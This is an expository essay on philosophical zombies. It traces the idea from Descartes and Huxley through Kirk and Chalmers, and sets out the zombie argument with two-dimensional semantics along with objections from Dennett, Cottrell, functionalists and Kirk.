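# Philosophical zombies, epiphenomenalism and the causal work of phenomenal consciousness

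## What the question is and the terms it needs

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a conscious human but has no experience. Philosophers use the idea to test theories of how consciousness relates to the physical world, though hardly anyone thinks zombies exist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* uses the smell of coffee as an example. A woman passes a café where someone is roasting beans and says, "Mm! I love that smell!" A physical twin of hers, in a physically identical street, would have the same molecules reach her nose and the same nerves fire. She would say the same words and go in to buy a cup, but she would have no experience of the smell or of anything else. The questions are whether such a twin is possible and, if so, what the woman's experience does, given that the twin does all the same things without it.

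"Experience" is short for phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. Ned Block admits in *Concepts of Consciousness* that nobody can define the term without circularity. The best one can do is point to cases such as seeing, tasting and being in pain. Block separates it from access consciousness, which a state has when its content is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. The twin outside the café has access consciousness, since the information that there is coffee nearby reaches the parts of the brain that control planning, speech and walking. Some of Block's critics reply that a creature with only access consciousness would not be conscious in any sense. Block has some sympathy with them but keeps the term "access consciousness".

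### Three kinds of duplicate

A behavioural duplicate of the woman behaves as she would in every situation, though its internal workings may differ from hers. A body operated by remote control could be one, if the operator were good enough. A functional duplicate also shares her internal causal organisation. If the smell causes a state in her that leads her to speak, the duplicate has a state with the same causes and effects. It may be made of different material, such as silicon chips instead of neurons. A physical duplicate has the same matter in the same arrangement, and only a physical duplicate without experience counts as a zombie here.

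The strictness matters because physicalism holds that the physical facts fix all the facts, including those about experience. A physicalist who believes that experience depends on the chemistry of living nerve cells can accept that a silicon copy of the woman feels nothing, because the copy differs from her physically and that difference can explain the missing experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many physicalists accept that behavioural or functional duplicates might lack experience. But no physical difference could explain why a physically identical twin lacked it.

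Functional duplicates matter for a different question, whether a machine could have experience. Block describes two camps that disagree about this. The computational camp thinks the material is irrelevant to the mind, just as the same computer could run on electricity or water pressure, while the biological camp thinks the material makes a difference. Whether zombies in the strict sense are possible does not settle the question, because a computer is not a physical duplicate of anybody. Even a proof that they are impossible would leave open whether a machine with the woman's functional organisation would experience the smell of the coffee.

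### What "possible" means

A claim is conceivable when reasoning alone cannot rule it out. It is conceivable that water is a chemical element, and people had to do chemistry to learn that it is not. A schoolchild can understand what a circle is and still wonder whether its circumference divided by its diameter is a fraction of two whole numbers. But mathematicians can prove by reasoning alone that it is not, so a circle with that property is inconceivable in this sense, even if the child seems to imagine one easily.

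Something is metaphysically possible if things could have been that way, even under different laws of nature. Gravity prevents a dropped cup from hanging in the air, but it is metaphysically possible for one to do so because there might have been no gravity. Something is nomologically possible if it is consistent with the actual laws of nature, such as a coffee cup the size of a car.

Something may be conceivable without being metaphysically possible. Many philosophers, following Saul Kripke, think that water could not have been an element, because a liquid without hydrogen would not have been water. Many physicalists likewise think that zombies are conceivable but impossible. Most people in the debate, including dualists, assume that zombies are nomologically impossible, because under the actual laws of nature a brain like the woman's comes with experience. They disagree about whether zombies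 are possible in the wider, metaphysical sense.

Kripke illustrated this disagreement by imagining that God has created the physical universe, down to the last particle, and asking whether God must do anything more for there to be experience in it. A physicalist has to answer no, because in making the woman's brain and its surroundings, God had already made the smell of coffee. Anyone who answers yes thinks that experience takes something beyond the physical facts. Property dualism is one such view. It holds that there are no souls, but that experience is a non-physical property of physical systems such as brains. God's remaining work might then be to lay down laws that attach experiences to brain states.

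Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) define physicalism as the claim that any possible world that is a physical duplicate of the actual one is a duplicate in every respect. The notes describe this as a slight oversimplification, and it faces at least one known complication. Some philosophers imagine a physical copy of this world that also contains non-physical "blockers", which stop brains from giving rise to experience, and suggest that a physicalist could allow zombies there. That is hard to reconcile with the view that experiences are identical to physical states. If the experience of smelling coffee is a brain state, nothing can block the experience while leaving that state in place.

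### Where the idea came from

René Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method* (1637), took animals to be automata and asked how we could tell a machine that looked and acted like a person from a real person. He allowed that the machine might cry out when touched in a certain place, but thought it could never arrange its words to suit whatever was said to it. He thought it would also fail at some tasks, because its organs would need a special arrangement for each action, whereas reason can be used on every occasion. The philosopher Robert Kirk has credited Descartes with thinking up the zombie. That seems generous, because a zombie would pass both tests, and Descartes thought no machine could.

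Two centuries later, physiologists had begun to explain behaviour by events in nerves and muscles, and many scientists accepted causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. In August 1874 the biologist T. H. Huxley lectured on Descartes' automata to the British Association. The published version, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), describes at length a former sergeant who from time to time fell into an abnormal state in which he ignored pins and electric shocks and drank vinegar like water. In this state he also wrote his general a letter asking for a medal, and once sang three songs in a row, apparently mistaking a patch of sunlight for footlights. Huxley granted that nobody could prove whether the man felt anything.

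Unlike Descartes, Huxley thought that animals have experience, because something so complex was unlikely to have first appeared in human beings. But he compared animal consciousness to the steam-whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing its machinery, and he extended the point to people, writing that "we are conscious automata". This view, that physical events cause experience but experience has no physical effects, is now called epiphenomenalism. As evidence, Huxley pointed to frogs that still hop and swim without the front part of their brains and, he thought, without consciousness. At most, this shows that hopping does not require experience, not that experience does nothing in a frog that has it.

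In *Are We Automata?* (1879), the psychologist William James attacked epiphenomenalism, the theory that feeling affects the nerves no more than a shadow affects the traveller who casts it. He argued partly from the fact that harmful things such as burns and suffocation hurt, while beneficial things such as food and rest please. If pain and pleasure affected what animals do, natural selection would account for this pattern, since an animal that enjoyed suffocating would soon die. If they have no effects, it is hard to see why burning should not be pleasant and breathing painful. James called this evidence circumstantial and conceded that nobody understood how feeling and nerve could act on each other, but he thought that believing experience has effects was, on balance, "the slighter error".

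G. F. Stout (1931) argued in *Mind & Matter* that if epiphenomenalism were true, the physical world could have run exactly as it has without anyone ever experiencing anything. The same bodies would have built the same bridges, made the same speeches in Parliament and argued just as much about materialism. Stout was describing a zombie world, though he didn't use that term, in order to reject it as something common sense finds incredible. Broad (1931) reviewed the book in *Critical Notices* and illustrated the difficulty with the manuscript of *Hamlet*. If physical causes alone moved the hand that wrote it, it is an unexplained coincidence that thoughts fitting the words arose at just that moment. The same coincidence recurs whenever anyone makes something on purpose.

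In 1970 Keith Campbell described an "imitation man" whose brain states matched a normal person's in all their physical and chemical properties, but who felt no pain and saw no colours. Campbell used this example against the identity theory, the physicalist view that mental states are brain states, whereas Stout's similar world had been a problem for a kind of dualism.

Kirk gave philosophical zombies their name. In two 1974 papers, "Sentience and Behaviour" and "Zombies v. Materialists", Kirk argued that physicalists must hold that the physical truths entail the mental ones by logical or conceptual necessity, and that this entailment fails if zombies are possible. Kirk's 2005 book, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Zombies and Consciousness*, describes how the idea had turned Kirk from a "hard-nosed physicalist" into a "zombie freak". By 2005 Kirk had rejected the idea. In *Zapping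 the Zombies* (2009), Kirk argues that it is incoherent because people notice and compare their experiences, which they could not do if experiences had no effects. The 1974 argument drew little attention at the time, according to Sepetyi (2021). It became famous when David Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), built a systematic case against physicalism on the possibility of a zombie world.

### Three claims that people run together

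People who discuss zombies tend to confuse three claims. The first is that zombies are possible. The second is that experience has no effects, as epiphenomenalists believe. The third is conscious inessentialism, the thesis that any intelligent activity done with consciousness could in principle be done without it. A person can assert any one of these without asserting the others, although some of them support each other.

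The possibility of zombies doesn't imply epiphenomenalism, because the first is about how things could have been and the second is about how they are. Kirk points out that a dualist may accept that a zombie world is conceivable and still hold that experience has physical effects in the actual world. A dualist may also accept that a zombie world is possible and hold the same view. For example, the smell might be non-physical and help to send the woman into the café, even if physical causes alone would produce the same movements under other laws. Kirk does think that anyone who finds zombies conceivable must also find it conceivable that experience has no physical effects, but this is weaker than believing that it has none.

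The inference from epiphenomenalism to the possibility of zombies is easier, though not automatic. If experience is a non-physical by-product with no effects, it seems that one could remove it without changing the physical world. This assumes that the laws connecting brains with experience could have been different. A philosopher who thinks that no law of nature could have been different can accept epiphenomenalism and still deny that zombies are possible.

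Todd Moody's *Conversations with Zombies* argues from conscious inessentialism to the possibility of zombies. If no mental activity requires consciousness, then no overt behaviour does, and so a whole world of zombies could evolve. But it follows only that beings without consciousness could behave like people, and such beings might be quite different inside. A physicalist can consistently hold that some machine could converse as well as any human being and feel nothing, and that every physical copy of a human being must have experience.

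Whether the possibility of zombies implies conscious inessentialism depends on what "in principle" covers. If it covers worlds with other laws of nature, a zombie would itself be an example of intelligent activity without experience, provided that what it does counts as intelligent. If it covers only what the actual laws allow, the possibility of zombies doesn't imply inessentialism, because it might be that under those laws every system clever enough to run a café has experience.

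Being idle is also different from being unnecessary. Legs get a person across a room, although wheels would do the job too. In the same way, experience might do work in human thought while some other mechanism did that work in another kind of creature. Experience might also be idle but unavoidable. Huxley compared the sensation the brain gives off to the heat an iron rod gives off when hammered. The heat does not swing the hammer, yet nobody can pound a rod without warming it. If every process that could produce intelligent behaviour gave off experience in that way, every intelligent creature would have experience, even though the experience did nothing.

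## The zombie argument, step by step

The argument that made zombies famous is short. Kind (2011), in *Chalmers' Zombie Argument*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep physicalism has to reject at least one of them. Few people object to the step from possible zombies to the falsity of physicalism, because physicalism rules out zombies almost by definition. Most of the dispute is about whether zombies are conceivable, and whether conceivability is any guide to possibility. Many philosophers doubt that anyone can establish what the world contains by thinking alone, as the argument requires.

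### How strict "conceivable" has to be

On a loose standard, a situation is conceivable if a person could fully master one of the concepts involved without having the other. Someone can know perfectly well what pain is without having heard of C-fibres, the nerve fibres that philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever physical state goes with pain. By this standard, C-fibres could conceivably fire without pain. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same standard would also make the schoolchild's circle conceivable, whose circumference divided by its diameter is a fraction of two whole numbers. If everything conceivable in this loose sense were possible, such a circle would be possible, even though it is mathematically impossible.

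A weaker standard of conceivability therefore makes it easier to agree that zombies are conceivable but harder to agree that conceivable things are possible. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers uses a strict standard, which he calls ideal conceivability. It requires that no reasoning, however good, could rule the claim out, so the schoolchild's circle doesn't meet it.

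People can also misdescribe what they imagine. Fermat's last theorem implies that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to a third such cube. Someone might claim to imagine the theorem being false by picturing eminent mathematicians announcing a counterexample. Chalmers replies that this person has only imagined some mathematicians making a mistake. A critic of the zombie argument can similarly suspect that people who think they have imagined a physical duplicate without experience have really imagined something else.

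Chalmers argues that the high standard is useful even though none of us is an ideal reasoner, because we often know what an ideal reasoner would find. For example, we know that even an ideal reasoner could not make it coherent that 0 equals 1, or work out whether there is a table in the room without looking.

"Conceivable" also has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, zombies are conceivable if reasoning cannot rule them out. In the stronger sense, they are conceivable if we can imagine one clearly and keep filling in details without running into a contradiction. The stronger sense makes the premise that zombies are conceivable harder to establish, but gives better grounds for inferring that they are possible. Chalmers thinks zombies are conceivable in both senses.

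### Reasons to think that zombies are conceivable

Chalmers starts by placing the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the description of a zombie contains a contradiction. He compares zombies to a mile-high unicycle. Nobody can derive the possibility of such a unicycle from anything more obvious, but the description seems coherent, and a person who thinks it contains a contradiction ought to say where. Chalmers finds the description of a zombie equally coherent. The comparison is a little generous, because everyone agrees on what makes something a unicycle, but people disagree about what makes a state an experience, so a contradiction would be easier to miss. The case therefore needs more support, and Chalmers offers several further arguments.

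One of them borrows an example from Block, in which the population of China performs the functions of a brain, with one person for each neuron and radio links connecting them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, tiny people disable your brain and take over its functions, while the rest of your body keeps working. Each of them uses a phone to receive and send the signals of one neuron. Philosophers call the result a homunculus-head.

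Many people suspect that a homunculus-head would feel nothing. Chalmers suspects that it would have experience, but the argument requires only that someone can say it feels nothing without contradicting themselves. Putting neurons back in place of the tiny people keeps the organisation the same and produces a physical duplicate of you. If it is coherent to suppose that the system feels nothing when people pass the signals along, it is hard to see why that would become incoherent when cells do it.

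This argument will not persuade someone who thinks "having experience" just means having the right functional organisation, because for them it was never an open question whether the homunculus-head feels anything. It works better against people who can imagine a silicon copy without experience but find a physical copy without experience absurd. They have to explain how the idea of a neuron implies experience, and Chalmers suspects that they are just used to finding the two together. They may reply that neurons matter for some reason that nobody could discover by thought alone. But then they concede that zombies are conceivable, and the dispute becomes whether zombies are possible.

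A physical duplicate of you with different experiences would threaten physicalism as much as one with no experiences. Suppose that red things look to your physical twin the way blue things look to you, and blue things look to the twin the way red things look to you. The twin still calls fire engines "red", as you do, so nobody would notice. Some philosophers object that human colour vision is too asymmetrical for a clean swap, because people can distinguish more shades of red than of yellow and react differently to warm and cool colours. Chalmers replies that a mismatch between experience and reaction would be odd but not contradictory, and that in any case there could be creatures that see exactly two colours, with no such asymmetry between them.

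If an inverted twin were conceivable and a zombie were not, physical facts might explain why there is experience at all, but not why red looks the way it does. That would still be a problem for physicalism. In the later paper, Chalmers needs only a conceivable physical duplicate who, for a moment, sees a slightly different shade at one point in the background. Some critics of zombies rely on how strange it is for a being without experience to talk about its experiences. They would need a different objection to this duplicate, who does have experiences.

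Chalmers also argues from the way we know about experience. Someone who knew every physical fact about the universe, but had never had an experience, could work out that certain organisms reproduce, avoid fire and talk about their feelings. Nothing in those facts would show that the feelings exist, and this person might naturally conclude that the organisms only talk as if they had feelings. Philosophers have long worried about how we know that other people have minds, but not about how we know their heights, because enough physical information settles how tall someone is. Frank Jackson makes a related point in his knowledge argument, where a scientist called Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has never seen colour, and so does not know what seeing red is like.

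The most general argument is that physical facts do not imply experience in the way they imply life. The physical facts about a dog imply that it is alive, because being alive is roughly a matter of growing, reproducing and adapting, and the physical facts imply that the dog does these things. Vitalists thought that life required something more than physics, mostly because they doubted that any mechanism could do all this, and their doubts faded as biochemists found the mechanisms. For experience to follow from physical facts in the same way, having an experience would have to be a matter of doing something, such as making information available for speech and action. Chalmers thinks that any such analysis changes the subject from phenomenal consciousness to something like access consciousness. One sign of this is that functional concepts have vague boundaries, so whether a computer virus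 is alive depends partly on where we choose to draw the line. Whether a mouse feels anything does not seem to depend on such a choice.

If this is right, better physics would not help, because physics describes the structure of things and how they change, and such descriptions imply only further facts about structure and change. This is also the main reason for thinking that zombies are ideally conceivable, and not just conceivable to people who know too little neuroscience.

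These arguments overlap a good deal. Chalmers grants that they share the intuition that experience needs explaining over and above anything the brain does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that Kirk's 1974 arguments relied on much the same intuitions as the zombie idea they were meant to support. Someone who thinks nothing is left to explain once we understand how people discriminate, remember and report will probably not be persuaded by any of these arguments, and some philosophers go further and argue that zombies are incoherent.

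### Two ways of being possible

Even if zombies are conceivable by the strict standard, it may not follow that they are possible. The best-known reason for doubt is that we can conceive of water not being H2O, but if Kripke is right, water could not have been anything else.

Chalmers responds with two-dimensional semantics, a theory on which what a word refers to depends on possible worlds in two ways. Imagine a world where the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes is another compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. We can treat this as a hypothesis about our own world. If chemists discovered that our lakes had always contained XYZ, we would conclude that water is XYZ. Or we can assume that our lakes contain H2O and treat the XYZ world as a way things might have gone. Kripke and the philosopher Hilary Putnam hold that, in that case, the liquid in its lakes only resembles water and is not water.

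The table gives the truth value of the sentence "Water is H2O" in each case.

| | Said of a world with H2O in its lakes | Said of a world with XYZ in its lakes |
|---|---|---|
| **If our own lakes contain H2O** | True | True |
| **If our own lakes contain XYZ** | False | False |

The top-right entry is "true" because, if our own lakes contain H2O, our word "water" refers to H2O even when we use it to talk about places where the lakes contain something else.

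A word's primary intension is what it picks out in each world when we treat that world as our own. For "water" this is roughly the clear, drinkable liquid around us, and people can know this without chemistry. It corresponds to the table's diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the sentence is true once and false once. A word's secondary intension is what it picks out in each world given how our own world turned out. Because our lakes contain H2O, the secondary intension of "water" is H2O. Only the top row of the table therefore counts, and the sentence is true in every cell of that row.

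Each intension yields a kind of possibility. A sentence is primarily possible if there is a world that would make it true if that world turned out to be ours. It is secondarily possible if it is true of some world when our words keep their actual reference. "Water is not H2O" is primarily possible but not secondarily possible. Philosophers ordinarily mean secondary possibility when they talk about metaphysical possibility.

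This makes the water example look like less of a problem for the principle that whatever is ideally conceivable is primarily possible. A person who conceives of water not being H2O has a possible world in mind, the one with XYZ in its lakes, and is wrong only to call the XYZ "water". Chalmers argues that Kripke's other examples work the same way. Heat could not have been anything other than the motion of molecules, but there is a possible world in which something else causes the sensation of heat, and people have that world in mind when they suppose that heat could have been something else. So none of these examples counts against the principle. Critics reject it on other grounds, and some hold that a world can be fully conceivable and still impossible.

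### The argument with P and Q

Let P be the complete physical truth about our world, and let Q be some truth about experience, for example that someone has it. In a zombie world, P is true and Q is false. The mature version of the argument, as Chalmers gives it, runs as follows:

1. "P and not Q" is conceivable.
2. If "P and not Q" is conceivable, it is primarily possible.
3. If "P and not Q" is primarily possible, then either it is secondarily possible or Russellian monism is true.
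4. If "P and not Q" is secondarily possible, physicalism is false.
5. So either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

The homunculus-head and similar thought experiments support the claim that "P and not Q" is conceivable. The argument then infers that "P and not Q" is primarily possible, using the principle that whatever is conceivable is primarily possible. The water example does not refute this principle.

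The step from secondary possibility to the falsity of physicalism places two requirements on Q. First, Q has to be true, because physicalism doesn't require the physical facts to guarantee experiences that nobody has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The 2D Argument Against Materialism* lists the truth of Q as a separate premise and notes that eliminative materialists deny it. Second, Q has to be a positive truth. If Q were the truth that a certain stone feels nothing, then P would be true and Q false in a physically identical world where a nonphysical pain is attached to the stone. A physicalist about our world can accept that such a world is possible. Chalmers avoids this problem by choosing a positive Q, or by adding to P the statement that the world contains nothing else.

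The remaining step is from primary to secondary possibility. Physicalists say that P could not have been true without Q, which is a claim about secondary possibility. They can therefore grant that "P and not Q" is primarily possible and ask whether the world it describes is really a physical duplicate of ours without experience. That world may only resemble one, as XYZ resembles water, because what it lacks is not real experience or what it contains is not the same matter as ours.

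### Why pain is not like water

Kripke gave a reason in *Naming and Necessity* (1972) to think that we are not being misled about experience. He was arguing against the theory that pain is the firing of C-fibres, just as water is H2O. If that theory is true, C-fibres could not fire without pain, yet it seems that they could. A defender might reply that we have imagined only something that resembles the absence of pain, just as someone who seems to imagine water without H2O has imagined only something that resembles water. But then a person whose C-fibres were firing and who felt nothing would be in pain without feeling it, which Kripke thought impossible because to be in pain is to feel it.

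Kripke thought this made no sense. Something can look and taste like water without being water, because the look and taste are only signs by which we recognise it. But the feeling of pain is the pain itself, so a state is pain if and only if it feels like pain. In two-dimensional terms, "pain" has the same primary and secondary intension, and Chalmers extends this claim to words for experience in general.

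Kripke also argued from the apparent possibility of pain without C-fibres, or even without a body. Chalmers thinks that this part of the argument does not threaten physicalism. A physicalist about our world can accept that spirits feel pain in some other possible world, just as a biologist can accept that non-physical living things might have existed without becoming a dualist about life. The possibility of C-fibres firing without pain does threaten physicalism, because it means that God, after creating the nerves, would have had to do something more to make their firing painful.

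Some philosophers deny that "pain" works as Kripke said, but Chalmers has a reply that does not depend on how the word works. Suppose "pain" refers to the firing of C-fibres, and the feeling is only our way of recognising it. Our world still contains the feeling, and we can ask whether every physical duplicate of our world must contain it too. We recognise water as a clear, drinkable liquid, and every physical duplicate of our world must contain such a liquid. The XYZ world is not a physical duplicate of ours, since its lakes have a different chemistry, and nobody can coherently describe a physical duplicate of ours without such a liquid. If somebody could, physicalists would find water as hard to account for as pain.

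### How Russellian monism gets in

The suggestion that we are being misled about matter is harder to dismiss. Physicists tell us what mass does: it makes things hard to accelerate, and things that have it attract one another. Perhaps "mass" refers to whatever property does this in our world, much as "water" refers to whatever fills our lakes. In another world, a different property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", might do the same without being mass. He imagines similar stand-ins for spin and charge. A world built from these properties would obey the same equations as ours, and a woman in it would walk past a café and say she loved the smell. If that world turned out to be ours, P would be true. But given that our world contains mass, the schmass world is not a physical duplicate of ours.

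Suppose that every world that makes "P and not Q" primarily possible is like this. Then the structure that physics describes could exist without experience, but not if it came with the properties that actually underlie it. This is Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only structure and dispositions, and that what underlies them also makes up experience. On this view, people who imagine zombies keep the structure but, without realizing it, leave out the properties that make up experience. Anyone who accepts that zombies are primarily possible, and that words for experience work as Kripke said, has to accept either Russellian monism or that zombies are possible in the ordinary sense as well.

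In 1996 Chalmers discussed this way out but thought it rested on a mistake about words, because anything that behaved exactly as an electron does would be an electron. The later paper treats the opposite view of words such as "mass" as more plausible, which is why Russellian monism now appears in the conclusion. The simpler reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes that we know from physical theory exactly what a term such as "quark" refers to, so it concludes outright that physicalism is false. Whether Russellian monism is a form of physicalism depends on whether the underlying properties count as physical. Chalmers allows that they might, but expects many physicalists to dislike the result.

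### What the argument would show

If the argument is sound, the most familiar kind of physicalism is wrong, because facts about the structure and behaviour of matter do not determine the facts about experience. One alternative is property dualism, the view Chalmers develops.

The argument shows very little about what causes behaviour. The philosopher John Perry has objected that people find zombies conceivable only if they already assume that experience causes nothing. Chalmers replies that some people find zombies conceivable without assuming this. Physicalists who think that zombies are conceivable but impossible can say that pain is a brain state, and that this state makes people pull their hands away.

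Interactionist dualists think that experience is non-physical and has physical effects, and they too can accept that zombies are possible. If the woman's experience of smelling coffee helps to turn her towards the café door, then the causes of her zombie twin's movement either have a gap where the experience would be or include something else that fills it. Chalmers finds such gaps conceivable.

The possibility of zombies implies epiphenomenalism only with the further premise that physical causes in our own world are enough to produce everything people do. Chalmers adds this premise on the basis of contemporary science, and nobody could have established it by thinking about zombies.

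## Whether zombies can be coherently conceived

Several philosophers have taken up Chalmers's challenge to say where the description of a zombie contains a contradiction. To succeed, they have to show that reasoning alone rules zombies out, not just that zombies are bizarre or that nobody will ever meet one.

### What people leave out when they imagine a zombie

Daniel Dennett (1995) argues in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* that people who claim to conceive of zombies have imagined something less capable than a person, which the definition doesn't allow. For example, Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger had written that words for mental states would be very unlikely to evolve among zombies. But such words would be exactly as likely to evolve among beings who behave just as we do as they were among us. Dennett's students made a similar mistake when they supposed that zombies would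 pull their hands off hot stoves but would not be upset by memories of pain.

Dennett invented the "zimbo" to prevent this mistake. He uses "zombie" loosely, for any creature without experience, perhaps including a moth. A zimbo is a zombie that also monitors its own internal states, including the monitoring itself. It can register damage to its hand, register that it has done so, and wonder why the damage bothers it so much. In a Turing test, a judge questions a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a person. Only a zimbo could pass a demanding version, because the judge could ask what it had been like to answer the previous question. A physical duplicate of a human would have to be a zimbo, since it would have a human brain.

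Dennett then asks what a zimbo is missing. A damage signal may just trigger withdrawal in a simple animal, but in a person other plans can override the signal, and the conflict between them leaves memories, provokes complaints and changes what the person wants. Dennett holds that the hurting consists of effects like these. If defenders of zombies agree, they have to admit that zimbos are conscious and that the idea of a human zombie is therefore contradictory. If they insist that something is still missing, they have to say what it is, even though zimbos already have everything people usually mention to convey how much a pain hurts.

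Dennett compares experience to health. Somebody might claim that although we need to be healthy to pole-vault, a being with no health could in principle pole-vault just as well, and then wonder what health is for. This puzzle arises only for someone who thinks of health as an extra part that could go missing while every organ worked perfectly. The comparison explains Dennett's view well but gives it little support. We can't coherently say that a person whose organs all work perfectly is unhealthy, but philosophers dispute whether we can coherently say that such a person feels nothing.

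Chalmers's zombie twin can report on its internal states and direct its attention, so the charge of careless imagining doesn't fit him. In a passage that Frankish (2005) reprints in *Consciousness*, Chalmers also answers the worry that nobody can imagine billions of neurons in detail. He argues that neurons would not imply experience just by being numerous and complicated, so the details could matter only through the capacities they support, such as perceiving, categorising and reporting. We can include those capacities directly in the description of the zombie, and Chalmers finds the description as coherent as before.

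When asked what a zimbo is missing, defenders can also point to something very familiar, such as what a burn feels like. Dennett will reply that a zimbo would claim to have that feeling with equal confidence, which raises the separate problem of how we know that we are not zimbos. He also compares believing in zombies to believing in gremlins that have no effects. In *Zombies explained* (2000), Polger replies that the possibility of functional duplicates without experience does not mean that experience has no effects in us. Something else might do in the duplicate what experience does in a person.

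### Whether the burden of proof is shared

The economist Allin Cottrell (1999) sides with Dennett but concedes that Chalmers avoids the obvious inconsistencies. He objects that repeating "normal behaviour, nothing inside" without contradicting oneself is not yet conceiving of anything. We can conceive of a unicorn, and can check this by drawing one. We can even conceive of a man who behaves normally although his skull contains only sawdust, since a film could show his blank brain scan and the surgeon's amazement. But a film about a zombie would look exactly like a film about anybody else. Cottrell concludes that a neutral umpire would ask both sides for their reasons, rather than presume that zombies are conceivable until somebody finds a contradiction.

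That seems fair, and it weakens Chalmers's comparison with the mile-high unicycle. But it doesn't show that zombies are inconceivable, because a film can't show that an ordinary person has experience either. If a description made sense only when we could film the difference it describes, we couldn't sensibly ask whether a fish feels anything when it is hooked.

Cottrell also proposes an easier exercise, which is to imagine someone who has lost all visual experience but still gets all the usual information through the eyes, just as quickly. This person behaves normally except for talking about the loss. Looking out of the window, the person describes lemon-yellow leaves moving in the wind and sunlight glancing off parked cars, then adds that none of this is really seeing, only "registering". Cottrell thinks we would never believe the last remark and would suspect a strange delusion. He argues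 that if we can't make sense of losing one kind of experience in this way, we can hardly make sense of losing every kind and never mentioning it.

Many readers will share this reaction, but it mostly concerns what we would believe about someone we met. Chalmers agrees that a being with all our capacities would in fact have experience, so he too would expect the person to be mistaken. Cottrell's best evidence that the reaction shows more than this comes from Chalmers himself, who calls a related case, in which people's experiences keep changing without their noticing, "only just" logically possible. Logical possibility doesn't come in degrees, so "only just" suggests that Chalmers is reporting how much he can imagine, and other people may not be able to imagine as much.

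### Defining experience by what it does

Functionalism provides a more direct argument that zombies are contradictory. Functionalists hold that what makes a state a pain is its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Suppose the word "pain" just means a state that bodily damage typically causes and that leads to wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. Your zombie twin is in such a state whenever you are, so by definition it is in pain. The same reasoning applies to every other experience, so the idea of a zombie would be contradictory, like the idea of a married bachelor.

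The argument works only if functionalism is a claim about the meaning of mental terms. If functionalism were a scientific discovery, like the chemical composition of water, reasoning alone would not rule out zombies.

People who find zombies conceivable already accept that the twin has a state with the right causes and effects, but they deny that this is all "pain" means. Defining pain solely by its causes and effects therefore assumes the answer. Chalmers points out that one could prove in the same way that a mile-high unicycle is impossible, by defining a unicycle as something shorter than the Statue of Liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same criticism of behaviourist arguments against zombies, which presuppose that having a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

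Functionalism can still help here because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, any independent argument for it is also an argument against zombies. A functionalist might argue that no other account explains how we come to know about our own experiences. But even some physicalists prefer not to rely on the definition. In *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*, Katalin Balog grants that nothing in our concept of consciousness rules zombies out, because she does not want the defence of physicalism to depend on such a contentious claim about meaning.

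### Kirk's argument from contact with experience

Kirk tries to find a contradiction without first defining experience in terms of its causal role. His target is the epiphenomenalist picture of the mind, which he thinks every believer in conceivable zombies has to accept as coherent. In this picture people consist of nothing but working bodies and inert, non-physical qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Kirk's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

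1. If zombies are conceivable, it is also conceivable that a zombie acquires inert qualia and so becomes conscious as we are.
2. Conscious people attend to their experiences, remember them and compare them.
3. These activities are causal processes. Remembering, for example, requires something to leave a trace and something later to make use of it.
4. Inert qualia can't carry out such processes, so the body has to do all the work.
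5. Nothing in the picture could make the body's processes be about the qualia.
6. So these people would both have to be in contact with their experiences and be unable to be.

Kirk argues that the thinking could not go on among the qualia themselves, with some affecting others, because physical events already cause all the qualia and leave nothing for other qualia to cause. Defenders also cannot say that we only seem to think about our experiences, because they would be admitting that they had never thought about the qualia they were discussing. An epiphenomenalist can still say that the taste of a wine only seems to make someone buy another bottle, when the underlying brain process is responsible.

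The fifth step needs the most support, and the sole-pictures story is meant to provide it. Kirk imagines a zombie twin called Zob. The laws of nature in Zob's world change, so that the visual processes in his brain produce constantly changing coloured pictures on the soles of his feet. Each significant feature of the brain processes has a matching feature in the pictures. If Kirk could look at Zob's feet, he would see an accurate record of his own visual experiences. But Zob never looks at his soles, and the pictures have no effect on his thinking, so he clearly isn't attending to them, comparing them, or talking about them when he describes what he sees.

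Now suppose the change in the laws gives Zob qualia instead of pictures. His brain produces them and they match his brain processes, as the pictures did. Kirk asks why Zob's thoughts should be about the qualia when they were not about the pictures. It doesn't help that qualia are non-physical, since making the pictures non-physical would not bring them to Zob's attention. Qualia are also invisible, which makes things worse, because Zob could at least have taken off his shoes and looked at the pictures. And if the qualia represent the scene in front of him because they match it, so do the pictures.

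Kirk later extended the argument from physical duplicates to functional ones. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the extended argument is that if experience required some ingredient beyond the right functional organisation, the ingredient would either change how its owner thinks, in which case the duplicates would not function alike, or make no such change, in which case its owner would have no contact with it. The reviewer found both the physical and functional versions convincing. The functional version would also count against physicalists who think that experience depends on what brains are made of.

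### How defenders can answer Kirk

One reply, from Howard Robinson, is that a thought can be about an experience that didn't cause it, provided that both come from the same source in the brain. But Zob's thoughts and sole-pictures also share a source, so anyone who gives this reply still has to explain why his thoughts aren't about the sole-pictures.

Sepetyi (2021), in *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide*, gives a better reply to Kirk. Kirk assumes that attending and remembering are physical processes, but a dualist may hold that conscious thought is as non-physical as pain. A zombie would then lack conscious thought as well as sensation. If it acquired both, its new pains could cause new thoughts about pain, even if neither affected its body. When Kirk argues that qualia can't affect one another, he overlooks causal chains in which a brain event produces a pain and the pain produces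 a thought. Kirk answers that causation is contingent, so we could also conceive of a version in which the non-physical items don't affect one another either.

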